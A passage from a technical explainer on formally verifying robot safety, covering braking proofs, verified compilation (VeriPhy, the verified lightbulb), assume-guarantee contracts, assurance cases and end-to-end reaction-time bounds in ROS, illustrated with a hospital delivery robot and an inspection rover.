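The first term is the braking distance and the second is the reaction travel, the distance the robot covers before it starts to brake. If the delivery robot drives at 1 m/s, brakes at 0.5 m/s² and decides every 0.2 seconds, it needs 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 m to stop. If it could also accelerate at 0.5 m/s² during those 0.2 seconds, it would need 1.42 m. On a real robot, ε has to include every delay from when the person appears until the brakes act, and finding that total requires a separate timing analysis.

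The condition t ≤ ε is an assumption that the car's software makes a new decision at least every ε seconds, so the proof does not cover a controller that hangs, as Remote Agent did.

The theorem also rules out passing the sign, but it doesn't require the car to get anywhere or even to stop. A short calculation shows that the delivery robot does stop, because constant braking brings its speed to zero after v/b, or 2 seconds. Progress can be proved for larger systems too. According to *Formal Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Theorem Proving* (2020), Platzer and colleagues used KeYmaera, the forerunner of KeYmaera X, to verify both liveness and safety for the European Train Control System.

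### Errors in the sensors and brakes

The condition above uses the true distance, true speed and true braking rate, none of which the robot knows exactly. An engineer can add the errors to the model. If d is the true distance and r the reported one, the program

r := *; ?(−δ ≤ r − d ≤ δ)

sets r to any value within δ of the truth. Because [α]φ covers every possible run, the proof then has to work for every error in that range. If the reported speed u may also be wrong by up to η, and the brakes always achieve at least b_min, the robot may keep driving only if

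r − δ ≥ (u + η)²/2b_min + ε(u + η)

Suppose the distance may be wrong by 0.3 m and the speed by 0.1 m/s, and the brakes may achieve only 0.4 m/s² instead of 0.5. At a reported speed of 1 m/s, the required distance rises from 1.2 m to 2.03 m.

Unlike stop signs, people also move. Fulton and colleagues point out that such proofs require the designer to know what everyone else in the scene might do. If a person may walk towards the delivery robot at 1.5 m/s, they cover 3.3 m during the 2.2 seconds the robot takes to react and stop. Even with perfect sensors and brakes, the robot needs a gap of 4.5 m to stop before they meet.

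These margins don't help if the model is wrong. If a wet floor halves the robot's braking rate, its braking distance doubles, and the theorem is still valid but no longer applies to the robot. Fulton and colleagues therefore recommend checking the modelling assumptions continually while the system runs.

### From the model to machine code

A proof about a hybrid program does not cover the code on the robot's processor, but engineers can use the test from the proof to restrict that code. Fulton and colleagues describe doing this with a controller that learns by trial and error. The controller may brake in any state but accelerate only where the test is true, so its own choices need no proof.

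The ModelPlex method derives such checks from a verified model. A controller monitor checks whether the model permits each decision, and a plant monitor checks whether the measured motion fits the model's equations. But *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that these checks are still formulas in real arithmetic. A processor works with limited precision, so a rounding error near a threshold could make a check pass when it should fail.

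VeriPhy, which Bohrer and colleagues introduced in 2018, closes this gap. It takes a model verified in KeYmaera X and produces machine code for a sandbox, a protective layer around an unverified controller. A chain of proofs in theorem provers connects the model to the code. The last step uses CakeML, a programming language whose verified compiler can target several kinds of processor. *HELIX* (2026) also concerns verified compilation of control systems, but its target is LLVM IR, an intermediate language that another compiler must translate into machine code.

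A sandbox can brake the delivery robot when the reported distance fails the test, even if the agent never sends a stop command. The sandbox still depends on the distance reading, and its plant monitor can detect weak brakes only after the robot has failed to slow down as expected.

### The verified light switch

VeriPhy's proofs stop at machine code, so they assume that the processor executes the code correctly. *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues, 2021) gives a proof that also covers the processor. Its system is much simpler than a robot. It switches a light on or off when a command arrives over a network.

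*The Verified IoT Lightbulb* (Chlipala, Erbsen and colleagues, 2020) describes how the team first built a lightbulb controller from a commercial microcontroller and ordinary C code. They then replaced the hardware and the software separately with versions written in the proof assistant Coq, and showed that each worked with its conventional counterpart. The final proof covers the application, the device drivers, the compiler and the processor. The processor runs on a configurable chip wired to an Ethernet card and to a relay that switches the light.

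The theorem concerns the system's input and output trace, the list of its reads from and writes to the attached devices. *Flexible Instruction-Set Semantics via Type Classes* (Bourgeat, Clester and colleagues, 2021) summarises the theorem as saying that the processor's trace matches the source program's. The instruction set no longer appears in the statement, so an auditor need not check whether the compiler and the processor interpret it the same way.

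The theorem rules out wrong changes to the light but does not guarantee that a command will change it. This is because the proof, as outlined in the project's code repository, mit-plv's *bedrock2*, rests on an invariant of the machine, which implies that the trace so far is "good".

The theorem is a safety property because it would still hold if the machine froze after reading the command "on" but before writing to the relay. The invariant is true at that moment, as at every other, so the unfinished trace counts as good. If the machine froze there, the trace would not change and would still count as good, even though the light stayed off.

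According to the repository, the proof's invariant includes a property that the conclusion about the trace omits: the machine is always a finite number of steps from the end of a pass through the program's main loop. The program therefore cannot get stuck as long as the processor keeps executing instructions, but if the processor stalls, the pass does not finish.

Later work by the same group guarantees a response, at least from the software. Erbsen's 2023 thesis, *Foundational Integration Verification of Diverse Software and Hardware Components*, reports a proof that an Ethernet server's machine code will "always eventually satisfy a trace predicate". If the predicate is true only of traces in which the server has dealt with every message it has read, the theorem rules out a program that freezes halfway through a message. In *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server*,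 Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues (2024) verified all the software of a server that flips one bit when it receives an authenticated message.

In *Foundational Verification of Running-Time Bounds for Interactive Programs*, Tockman (2025) returned to the light switch and added time limits measured from the arrival of a network packet. A paper of the same title by Tockman, Singh and colleagues (2026) describes the result as a bound on the time until the attached device acts. Such a bound guarantees that the command has an effect as long as the processor keeps running. The final theorems assume this because they rest on a formal description of the machine language. For a different RISC-V processor, *Comprehensive Formal Verification* (2025) proves that its exchanges with memory are correct and keep happening, which is the kind of result a complete guarantee would need.

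Even then, the guarantee would not cover the whole path from the network cable to the light. Nobody verified the Ethernet card, and the trace ends with a write to the relay, so the theorem holds even if the bulb is burnt out. For the delivery robot, an equivalent proof would show only that the processor sends "zero speed" to the motors. A separate braking proof would have to show that the robot then stops.

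### When standing still is unsafe

In the stop-sign program, braking is the only choice that does not depend on a test. The proof can treat braking as always available because a car at rest before a stop sign is safe. Stopping is not a safe option for a fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop in the air, or for the Mars rover at waypoint B.

Cardoso and colleagues' Dafny model has the radiation at B falling over time. If it rose while the rover was parked there, standing still would violate the invariant. So would driving away, because the rover cannot leave instantly. A requirement that the rover could meet is a bounded response, with T as the longest safe exposure:

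□((at_B ∧ radiation) → ◇≤T ¬at_B)

Proving this requires more than proving a stop, because the rover must have working wheels, a route out and a safer place to go, and it must get there before T runs out.

The delivery robot has a similar problem at a fire door. Suppose the door needs 1 m of clear corridor to close, and the robot is 0.8 m long. The robot blocks the door if it stops with its front anywhere in a 1.8 m stretch. Driving more slowly does not shorten this stretch, and someone can still step out after the robot has checked that the far side is clear and entered. The robot therefore has to stop for the person and then move out of the doorway. If the person has fallen and cannot move aside, the robot has to reverse, so it also needs sensors that cover the corridor behind it.

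## Joining the proofs of separate components

Each step between the person in the corridor and the standing robot now has its own property and its own method: test data for the detector, model checking for the agent, a theorem about motion for the brakes. Logic can chain the four properties into the one that the hospital needs:

```
□(h → ◇s)
□(s → ◇b)
□(b → ◇c)
□(c → ◇e)
-----------
□(h → ◇e)
```

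If h is true at some point in a trace, □(h → ◇s) implies that s is true at that point or later. The outer □ in □(s → ◇b) means that s → ◇b holds at every point in the trace, including the one where s is true, so b is true there or later. Two more steps of the same kind show that e is true at the same point as h or later. The argument applies to every point where h is true, so it proves □(h → ◇e).

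The chain can also include the condition that the robot touches nobody (¬k) before it stops. If every link has the form □(h → (¬k U s)), and the last one is □(c → (¬k U (e ∧ ¬k))), then □(h → (¬k U (e ∧ ¬k))) follows in the same way. But a model checker cannot prove ¬k U b about the agent, because the agent's program contains no distances. So the braking proof has to rule out contact for the whole chain, which requires a limit on the total delay of the other links.

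When links hold only with some probability, their probabilities multiply. If a detector reports a person with probability 0.99 and the brakes respond to a command with probability 0.999, both work with probability at least 0.989. This bound requires the brake probability to hold in every situation that can follow a detection. An average over dry and wet floors is not enough, because people may appear mostly on wet floors.

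### When two proofs mean different things

The rule works only if the response in one property is the trigger in the next. The results for Benjumea and colleagues' obstacle-stopping robot did not meet this condition. Their AJPF result about the agent ended with the belief `stopped`, but their Dafny result about the separate stop override began with the variable `stop_requested`. An engineer can conclude □(p → ◇r) from □(p → ◇q) and □(q′ → ◇r) only after proving the bridging property that q always leads to q′.

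A mismatch is harder to notice when both proofs use the same word. For example, the delivery robot's detector might measure distance from a camera at the robot's centre, while the braking proof defines it from the front bumper, 0.4 m further forward. Both proofs refer to "a person at 1.2 m", so their formulas fit together. But a person the detector reports at that distance is only 0.8 m from the bumper, and the robot hits them because it needs 1.2 m to stop.

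Checking components together avoids some of these mismatches but requires a larger search. Rafiq, Bishop and Watson (2026) did this for a tunnel-inspection robot in *Model-driven assurance for robotic controllers*. They verified its mission controller and safety controller separately, then checked a model of the two running in step, covering 29 behaviours that were either part of the mission or responses to hazards such as gas and flooding. This covers the interaction between the controllers' models, but not the sensors or motors.

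### Contracts and the rules for combining them

Most components keep their promises only when their inputs are sensible, so engineers usually join contracts rather than bare response properties. A contract states what a component assumes of its inputs (A) and what it guarantees about its outputs (G). For robots built with ROS, Luckcuck and colleagues give each node a contract with the meaning

A(input) ⇒ ◇G(output)

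If a node receives a message that satisfies its assumption A, it eventually sends a message that satisfies its guarantee G. The word "eventually" allows for computation time, for which there are no exact figures.

Their rules depend on how the system's nodes are connected. When nodes form a line, the engineer shows that each node's guarantee implies the next node's assumption. Then, if the first node's assumption holds, the last node's guarantee eventually holds. This is the chaining rule again, with an explicit check at every connection. When one node feeds several others, its guarantee has to imply the assumption of each, and all their guarantees then eventually hold.

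Merging is harder because the guarantees of all the nodes that feed another node must together imply its assumption, and "eventually p" and "eventually q" do not imply "eventually p and q at once". Suppose the delivery robot's agent acts only when it has both a fresh report of a person and a fresh speed reading. The report could expire just before the reading arrives, and the reading could expire just before the next report. If this repeated forever, the agent would never act. Luckcuck and colleagues rule this out by assuming that a node's outputs persist once it has produced them. Users of the rules must make sure that this holds for their robot.

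They also give a rule for loops, which assumes that every node finishes its work and produces a correct result for each input. Engineers apply all the rules by hand. Luckcuck and colleagues reviewed 56 published verification studies and judged the approach suitable for the systems in 20 of them. Another 20 concerned swarms and other distributed systems, which the approach cannot handle.

### The nuclear-store rover

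Their main example is the simulated rover with twelve waypoints to inspect. They reduced its ROS programs to four nodes with these contracts:

| Node | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | nothing | It outputs exactly one estimated position. |
| Navigation | exactly one estimated position | It reports arrival at a place exactly when the command is to move there and the estimated position is there. |
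| Radiation sensor | a reading of 0 or more | On the command inspect(i), it confirms the inspection of waypoint i and classifies the reading: green below 120, orange from 120, red from 250. |
| Agent | a status of green, orange or red | At an uninspected waypoint, it commands an inspection. After an inspection with a green status, it commands a move to the next waypoint. If the status is orange or red, or no waypoint is left, it commands a move to the exit. |

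The contracts do not quite match the mission's requirements, under which the rover must inspect every waypoint whose radiation is not "red". The agent turns back at orange, so after a reading of 130 it leaves the remaining waypoints uninspected, which is cautious but breaks the requirement as written.

Two of the agent's guarantees can also contradict each other. When the rover returns to the exit (waypoint 0), it is at a waypoint it has never inspected. If the status is still red, the contract requires an inspection and a move in the same command. The formulas that Luckcuck and colleagues gave to AJPF avoid this contradiction because they require an inspection only when the agent has no belief about danger. The model checker therefore verified a more sensible property than the one in the contract.

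To derive a property of the whole system, they applied the merging rule to the navigation node, the sensor and the agent:

(exactly one estimated position) ∧ (reading ≥ 0) ⇒ ◇(the agent's guarantee)

The check where the sensor and agent join is trivial because the agent assumes only that the status is one of three colours, and the status cannot have any other value. A sensor node that reported every reading as green would pass the same check and give the same system property, because the merging rule drops the sensor's guarantee from its conclusion, and 120 and 250 with it. To prove the useful property, that a reading of 250 or more leads to a command to leave, an engineer has to chain the sensor's guarantee directly with the agent's.

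### From a red reading to the exit

Even that property would end with a command. The requirement is that the rover returns to the exit, and each link on the way has different support:

| Link | Support |
|---|---|
| The rover meets dangerous radiation → the sensor classifies it | only at waypoints, after an inspection command |
| A reading of 250 or more → red | a proof by hand about a short program |
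| Red → the belief `danger_red` | assumed when translating the contract for AJPF |
| `danger_red` → a command to move to the exit | an AJPF result about a belief |
| The command → the rover at the exit | simulated trials |

The sensor's contract does not require it to classify anything between waypoints, so a rover could drive past a leaking drum without reacting.

For the agent, the contract promises a move command. The property that AJPF checked is

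□(B danger_red → ◇B going(0))

where `going(0)` is the agent's own note that it is heading for the exit. The plan for a red reading adds the note and then issues the command:

```
+danger_red : { ~B going(0),
                B location_coordinate(0,door,X,Y,Z) }
    <- +going(0), move(X,Y,Z);
```

If a programmer deleted `move(X,Y,Z)`, the property would still hold, because the rover would record `going(0)` even while it stayed in the radiation. Luckcuck and colleagues used the belief because it contains a waypoint number, whereas the move command contains coordinates, which AJPF does not handle well. A command that contained the waypoint number, as the simulated Curiosity rover's `move_to_waypoint` did, would have let them check the action itself.

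They came closer to this with a second agent. To show that engineers can replace a node without redoing the other proofs, they wrote a new version of the agent in Dafny. It returns a list of commands, and Dafny proved that if the wheels are ready and the status is orange or red, the list contains a move to waypoint 0. Deleting that command would break the proof. However, the list may also contain other commands, the proof does not establish which comes first, and a programmer still has to rewrite the Dafny model as a ROS node.

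None of the contracts guarantees that a rover commanded to go to the exit will reach it. The navigation node's contract requires only that it report arrival correctly, so a rover that cannot move meets the contract as long as it never reports reaching the exit. The position is also only an estimate, and the localisation contract requires a single position but does not require it to be accurate. Luckcuck and colleagues checked the localisation contract by reading the code.

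Their navigation tests do provide some evidence of arrival. In 47 simulated trials, they sent the rover to a random location and measured how far from it the rover stopped. The error averaged 21.4 cm and ranged from 8 cm to 43 cm. They had set the navigation software's tolerance to 25 cm in each of two directions and concluded that the node met its contract. The average error is consistent with that tolerance, but the largest is not, because a rover within tolerance in both directions is at most 35 cm from its goal. The reported standard deviation of 4 mm is impossible. With 47 trials and this average, the smallest and largest errors imply a standard deviation of at least 3.7 cm, so the reported figure may be a typo for 4 cm.

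Luckcuck and colleagues state that the link between the contracts and the verification of each node is "not formal". The contracts guide the person checking the node, who chooses the method. This allows for trials and code review, which a single logic would exclude, but it also means that the rules can combine guarantees that no one has fully established. An earlier version of the approach, *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems* (2020), derived only that valid input to the detection component eventually makes the agent return the shortest path to the goal. It did not claim that the rover follows that path.

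### Starting from the system requirement

Working upwards from the contracts yields only what they imply, which may not be what the hospital or the nuclear site needs. Other tools work downwards. The engineer states the requirement for the whole system, and the tool checks whether the component contracts imply it.

AGREE, a tool for models of system architecture, uses a method that comes from aviation. *Compositional Verification of Architectural Models* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2012) treats each component as a black box with a contract and proves system properties from the contracts alone. In its flight control example, two copies of the guidance system run a procedure to agree on which one is in charge, and this procedure works only if the copies communicate in step. A standard design pattern guarantees that they do, provided messages arrive within certain time limits. The contracts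 make this timing assumption explicit, so whoever builds the hardware knows it must be checked there.

CoCoSpec is a contract language for Lustre, in which programs compute new outputs from their inputs at every tick of a clock. *CoCoSpec*, by Champion, Gurfinkel and colleagues, explains how the model checker Kind 2 replaces each inner component with its contract, then proves that the outer component meets its own contract. Kind 2 also proves that every inner component receives inputs that satisfy its assumptions. An additional check finds situations for which the contract lists no behaviour, which could reveal hazards that a robot's designers forgot.

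CoCoSpec contracts can express safety properties and responses with a deadline, but not a plain ◇, so □(h → ◇e) needs a time limit before Kind 2 can check it. A guarantee also applies only while the assumption has been true at every step so far. In the paper's example, a stopwatch's contract assumes that nobody presses both buttons at once. If somebody does so once, the contract guarantees nothing for the rest of the run. If a robot's contract assumes valid sensor readings, one invalid reading would remove the requirement to stop for people until someone restarts the robot. The designer can prevent this by also specifying what the robot must do when a reading is invalid, such as stop. According to FBK's *OCRA Language User Guide*, OCRA checks contracts written in linear temporal logic and can also express real-time limits.

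Bourbouh, Farrell and colleagues, in *Integrating Formal Verification and Assurance*, tried the downward method on a rover that explores a square grid, inspects places that are hotter than expected and returns to a charger. They wrote its 28 requirements in FRET. A tool called CoCoSim then translated the rover's design and the requirements for Kind 2. The results for the three main requirements were very different:

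- **The rover never runs out of battery.** Kind 2 proved this in under 20 seconds, because only two components mattered.
- **The rover visits every hot point it can reach.** The proof took minutes on a 3×3 grid and hours on a 4×4 grid. On larger grids it did not finish, even after several days.
- **The rover never hits an obstacle.** They could not prove this because they had no model of the vision component.

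The planner's verification uses Event-B, a method based on sets and proof, to get past the 4×4 grid limit. The proof holds for a grid of any size and shows that no plan passes through a square with a known obstacle, which rules out one cause of collisions. But an obstacle that the cameras miss is not in the planner's set of known obstacles, so a plan can pass through it and still satisfy the theorem.

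Luckcuck and colleagues worked upwards on the same rover, applying their rules to its contracts to derive that it recharges fully when required. They did not derive the property that it never runs out of battery, because nothing in their method required them to. They see this as an advantage, since deriving properties from contracts may reveal behaviour that nobody had thought to specify. For a known hazard, though, working downwards is safer. If an engineer starts with □(h → ◇e) and finds that the contracts do not imply it, they learn that a link is missing. An engineer working upwards may stop after deriving that a command is issued and not notice the missing link.

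*Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) presents a method that computes the contract of the whole system instead of checking one that the engineer supplies. Its example is a car with automatic emergency braking. A supervisor takes in the measured distance to an obstacle and commands a speed, the vehicle follows the command, and a third component predicts the remaining clearance. The method removes internal signals, such as the commanded speed, and leaves a contract between the measured distance and the clearance. It can also work out what a missing supervisor would have to guarantee, given a target for the system and the vehicle's contract. The results are sound but can be weaker than the exact answer, which the chosen form of logic cannot always express.

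Joining the contracts requires checking their numbers as well as their logic. At 10 m or less, the supervisor commands a stop. The vehicle's contract guarantees only that its speed at the next step will be within 0.5 m/s of the command, so the car may still be moving forward at 0.5 m/s after a command of zero. The contracts together therefore don't prove that the car will stand still.

### Promises that depend on each other

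Suppose the corridor's fire door opens after the delivery robot has approached it, and the robot approaches after the door has opened:

□(approach → ◇open)
□(open → ◇approach)

Both contracts hold in a run where the robot waits at one end of the corridor and the door stays shut forever. Anyone who uses each contract's promise to satisfy the other's assumption would wrongly conclude that the robot gets through. The two threads that halted Deep Space 1's executive were stuck in the same way, each waiting for the other.

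Circular reasoning is sound for some safety properties. For example, two robots might share a corridor, each guaranteed to keep to its own side as long as the other has done so up to the previous moment. If both start on their own sides, neither can be the first to cross, so both stay there forever. The argument works because each guarantee depends only on the past. CoCoSpec enforces this by letting a component's assumptions refer to its earlier outputs but not its current ones.

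Liveness promises, which say that something will eventually happen, have no such starting point. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) describes two responses to this problem. Stark's proof rule forbids circular dependencies among these promises, while a later rule by McMillan permits some. Luckcuck and colleagues take the simpler approach of excluding contracts that depend on each other. Their rover meets this restriction even though the agent sends commands to the navigation node and waits for its reports, because the assumptions are not circular. Navigation assumes only an estimated position and the sensor assumes only a reading of at least zero, and neither comes from the agent.

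### Fairness

Some promises hold only if the outside world cooperates again and again. A fairness assumption makes this explicit. If the hospital's network may lose every message, for example, nobody can prove that a stop command reaches the wheels. A common assumption is that the network does not lose a message for ever if the sender keeps trying:

□◇send → □◇receive

An agent can rely on this assumption if it repeats the stop command until it receives a confirmation. If it sends the command only once, □◇send is false, so the assumption allows the network to lose the only copy. Even when the agent repeats the command, the assumption does not limit how many copies the network may lose before one arrives.

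Fairness assumptions are easy to get slightly wrong. In the emergency-braking example, the supervisor has to let the car move again and again, which is possible only if the road keeps clearing. The case study that Narter and colleagues adapted made two assumptions: the urgent condition is absent again and again, and so is the warning condition. Traffic that alternates between urgent and warning for ever satisfies both, yet the road is never clear and the car never moves. They replaced the pair with a single stronger assumption:

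□◇(¬urgent ∧ ¬warning)

If the proof covers every pattern of traffic the contract allows, the supervisor must brake even in a traffic jam that never ends, where the contract's assumption fails and its guarantee does not apply. However long the jam has lasted, the road could still clear later, and then clear again and again. A supervisor that had driven into an obstacle during the jam would then have violated its contract, and it cannot determine in advance whether the road will clear in this way.

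### Assurance cases

Engineers use an assurance case to combine evidence that no common logic connects, such as a code review, 47 simulated trials and a theorem. An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. In the widely used Goal Structuring Notation, engineers draw this argument as a diagram, dividing the main claim into smaller claims until a piece of evidence supports each one.

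Bourbouh and colleagues built an assurance case for their grid rover after identifying 25 hazards. The part about the battery cites Kind 2's result and also argues that the formula matches the meaning of the English requirement, that the tools are trustworthy, that the different models describe the same rover, and that the result is valid under its assumptions about other components. Where no tool could compare the models, people reviewed them by hand. These claims are the bridging properties of the chaining rule, supported by judgement instead of proof. Bourbouh and colleagues found the work demanding and largely improvised, because experts in safety and in each tool had to uncover one another's unstated assumptions.

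A single score cannot replace such an argument. In *Modular Verification of Autonomous Space Robotics*, Farrell, Cardoso and colleagues (2019) proposed counting how many of three kinds of method (testing, simulation and formal methods) engineers had applied to each of a rover's four nodes. Their example scored 9 out of 12, or 75%. The score gives a failed vision system the same weight as any other node and omits the links between nodes.

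Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, automated part of this work for a robot that measures radiation at four waypoints. A safety wrapper, a program between the navigator and the motors, slows the robot when radiation reaches a warning level and stops it in place when radiation reaches a critical level. They modelled the wrapper in RoboChart, a notation for robot software that FDR4 can check, and the whole mission in PRISM. When a PRISM property changes, their software reruns the check and rebuilds the argument. People still have to link the RoboChart results by hand.

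Two of the RoboChart checks support each other. One requires that the right speed command follow each radiation reading. FDR4 compares only traces for this check, so a wrapper that took a reading and then froze would pass. Another check showed that the wrapper never deadlocks. After a reading, the speed requirement permits only one event, the correct command, and a wrapper that cannot deadlock must offer it, so a wrapper that passes both checks has to respond.

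The PRISM part contains a mismatch of meaning. The study describes one property as a guarantee that critical radiation always triggers the emergency mode, but the formula is

P≥1 [ ◇(critical ∧ emergency) ]

This requires every mission to include critical radiation. In the published model, each move has about a 2% chance of a critical reading and a mission has at most four moves, so the formula is false however well the wrapper works. Software that copies formulas and results into an assurance case cannot detect this, and a reviewer has to compare the formula with the claim. The description calls for a response property:

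P≥1 [ □(critical → ◇emergency) ]

The published model would also fail this check, this time because of how it combines the navigator and the wrapper. The robot's moves and the wrapper's mode changes are separate steps, which PRISM can take in either order. The robot can therefore move again and replace a critical reading with a safe one before the wrapper reacts. Preventing the robot from moving until the wrapper has processed the latest reading would fix this.

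## Proving that the response comes in time

Because □(h → ◇e) still holds if the delivery robot stops only after hitting someone, the requirement needs a deadline d, which makes it a bounded response:

□(h → ◇≤d e)

Whenever a hazard is detected (h), the action must be executed (e) at that moment or within the next d seconds. A finite run can therefore violate the requirement. Deadlines add up along a chain, so □(h → ◇≤d₁ s) and □(s → ◇≤d₂ b) together guarantee b within d₁ + d₂ seconds of h. If any link uses "eventually" without a time bound, the whole chain has no deadline.

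The value of d depends on how the robot moves. Suppose a faster model of the delivery robot drives at 1.5 m/s and brakes at 1.5 m/s², and a person steps out 1.5 m ahead. The braking distance is 1.5²/(2 × 1.5) = 0.75 m, so the robot can travel another 0.75 m, which takes 0.5 seconds, before its brakes must act. Braking takes one more second, so the robot should stop within 1.5 seconds.

A deadline of 1.5 seconds for e is still not quite right. A robot that never brakes reaches the person after one second, and the impact might bring it to rest in time to meet the deadline. It is safer to put the deadline on the start of braking,

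□(h → ◇≤0.5 braking)

and leave the rest to the braking proof. This formula covers people who appear at least 1.5 m away. If someone steps out 0.7 m ahead, even an instant reaction is too late, so the robot has to drive more slowly wherever that can happen.

### Adding clocks to the model

AJPF cannot check such a formula because it has no clock. Kamali, Dennis and colleagues met this problem with vehicle platoons, in which a human drives the front vehicle and the others follow it automatically. They combined AJPF with UPPAAL, a model checker for timed automata, in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2016).

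A timed automaton is a state machine with clocks that all advance at the same rate. A transition can have a condition on the clocks and can reset some of them to zero. A state can have a time limit by which the automaton must leave. For example, engineers estimated that changing lanes takes between 15 and 25 seconds. The model resets a clock x when the lane change begins, allows it to end only if x ≥ 15, and requires it to end by x = 25. UPPAAL then checks every duration in that range. Clocks have infinitely many possible values, but UPPAAL groups these values into sets described by inequalities, which leaves a finite number of cases to explore.

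To join a platoon, a vehicle sends a request to the leader, which tells another vehicle to open a gap. Once the gap is large enough, the leader sends its agreement, the driver changes lane, and the automatic controllers take over. Kamali and colleagues divided the verification in two:

- **The agent's choices.** AJPF checked the real Gwendolen program in an environment without times. A message that arrives "within 3 seconds" in reality arrives "eventually" in this environment. Removing the deadline only adds possible runs, so a property that holds on all of them also holds on the timed ones.
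- **The timing of the platoon.** UPPAAL checked a leader and three vehicles, with each agent reduced to an automaton that describes only its inputs and outputs.

They proved that the two results together cover the whole system, provided that the requirements never put a deadline on a belief, as in ◇≤5 B started, and that the agent's own computation takes no time. Ignoring computation time is reasonable when a lane change takes 20 seconds, but it would be wrong for a robot with half a second to react.

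Kamali and colleagues built the UPPAAL models by hand. To connect them to the program, they expressed the models' untimed behaviour as formulas and checked the agent code against these with AJPF. They hoped to generate the models automatically in later work.

The agent verification took around 12 hours in AJPF, whereas UPPAAL checked its properties in less than 3 seconds. One result was that a request to join always leads to the vehicle ahead opening a gap. Two others concerned times, with t as the clock that starts when a vehicle begins to join or leave:

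A□(join completed → 50 ≤ t ≤ 90)
A□(leave completed → 30 ≤ t ≤ 50)

A□ means "always, on every path". The published durations do not add up to these ranges. Leaving consists of opening a gap (5 to 15 seconds) and changing lane (15 to 25 seconds), for a total of 20 to 40 seconds. If opening a gap takes 15 to 25 seconds instead, the totals match both ranges, so the model probably used that figure.

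Neither formula is a bounded response, because each applies only to manoeuvres that are completed. A vehicle that asks to join and never does so satisfies the first one, and the model does allow a driver to fail to change lane in time. A bounded response would start from the request:

□(join requested → ◇≤90 (joined ∨ abandoned))

In UPPAAL, an engineer can check this by starting a clock at the request and proving that the automaton is never still waiting after the clock passes 90. The engineer must also check that time can always advance in the model. If a state has a time limit but no available exit, the run ends there, the clock never reaches 90, and the check passes even though the response never came.

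The verified agent also lacked two intended procedures for late messages, one to keep the platoon safe during a short communication delay and one to dissolve the platoon during a long delay. When Kamali and colleagues added these procedures, AJPF could no longer verify any property.

### Maximum reaction time

A timed model needs figures for how long each step takes. In most robots, the steps are periodic tasks, which are programs that run at fixed intervals. *End-To-End Latency of Cause-Effect Chains* (Günzel, Teper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that brakes for pedestrians. One task takes a camera image, another marks the pedestrians in it, and a third decides whether to brake. The maximum reaction time is the longest possible delay between an outside event, such as a person stepping out, and the system's first output that takes the event into account.

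Each task can add two delays. New data may arrive just after the task has read its input, so the data waits up to one period, T, for the next run. The run then takes up to the task's response time, R, which includes any time the task spends waiting for the processor. For n tasks in a row, this gives a bound that Davare and colleagues published in 2007:

maximum reaction time ≤ (T₁ + R₁) + (T₂ + R₂) + … + (Tₙ + Rₙ)

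The bound assumes that each task reads its input when it starts and writes its output when it finishes.

The delivery robot's camera takes a picture every 100 ms, and its agent starts a reasoning cycle every 100 ms. The wheel controller acts as soon as a command arrives, so it adds no wait.

| Step | Longest time (ms) | Total so far (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| wait for the next camera frame | 100 | 100 |
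| the detector finds the person and sends its message | 80 | 180 |
| wait for the agent's next cycle | 100 | 280 |
| the agent adds the belief and sends the stop command | 60 | 340 |
| the command travels to the wheel controller | 20 | 360 |
| the wheel controller applies the brakes | 50 | 410 |

The total of 410 ms is within the 500 ms available, and the robot stops about 13 cm short of the person. If one camera frame is lost, the robot waits another 100 ms for the next one. The total becomes 510 ms, and the robot touches the person at about 0.2 m/s.

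The robot cannot lose even one frame and still stop in time. An engineer who adds only the processing and delivery times would get 80 + 60 + 20 + 50 = 210 ms and wrongly conclude that it could lose two.

Measurements that start from the camera image's timestamp can mislead in a similar way, because they leave out the time between the hazard appearing and the camera capturing it. In an example from Günzel and colleagues, the longest delay from sample to output is 11 time units, but the maximum reaction time is 17. For the delivery robot, the corresponding figures are 310 and 410 ms.

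Günzel and colleagues also prove that an engineer can cut a chain anywhere, bound each piece separately and add the results. This result justifies chaining the deadlines of 180 ms from the hazard to the signal, 160 ms from the signal to the command and 70 ms from the command to the brakes. Each figure can come from a different method.

If the detector's message starts the agent's cycle directly, the second wait disappears and the total falls to 310 ms, or 410 ms with a lost frame.

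### When faster execution lengthens the delay

It seems natural to find the worst case by simulating the system with every task running as slowly as possible. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Scheduling Cause-Effect Chains without Timing Anomalies in End-to-End Latency*, show why this can fail. In their example, three tasks share one processor:

| Task | Period | Execution time | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
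| sensor | 2 | 0.5 to 1 | high |
| unrelated task | 6 | 0.5 to 2.5 | middle |
| output | 6 | 0.5 | low |

The output task reacts to what the sensor task has written. If every task takes its longest time, the maximum reaction time is 8. Suppose an event occurs just after time 0, when the sensor task has already taken its first sample. The sensor task samples the event at time 2 and writes the result at time 3.

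- If the unrelated task takes its full 2.5 units, the output task cannot start until 5.5. It reads the new result and reacts by time 6.
- If the unrelated task takes only 0.5 units, the output task starts at 1.5, before the event has been sampled. Its next run comes in the following period. If the unrelated task is slow this time, the output task reacts at time 12.

When a task outside the chain finished early, the reaction took twice as long, an effect called a timing anomaly. In the delivery robot, speeding up the mapping software could delay the stop, so the engineer has to repeat the timing analysis even after changes that look harmless.

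The sum of periods and response times is safe here because it does not depend on which run reads which data. It gives (2 + 1) + (6 + 6) = 15, which is above the 12 but higher than necessary. Zhu and colleagues remove the anomaly instead. They simulate the slowest case in advance, record which run of each task reads from which run of the previous one, and make the real system keep to this pattern. The slowest case is then the true worst case. In their experiments, this reduced the maximum reaction time by 9% to 12% on average. Their proof covers periodic tasks with fixed priorities on a single processor, a simpler setup than most robots use.

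### What engineers can bound in ROS 2

In ROS 2, the current generation of the Robot Operating System, the arrival of a message can trigger the agent's code directly, which should remove the wait for its next cycle. But ROS 2 has a scheduler of its own, the executor, which decides when each callback runs. A callback is a function that responds to a message or a timer. Casini, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2*, describe how the standard single-threaded executor works in releases from 2020 to 2024:

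1. It collects all the callbacks that are ready, but at most one instance of each.
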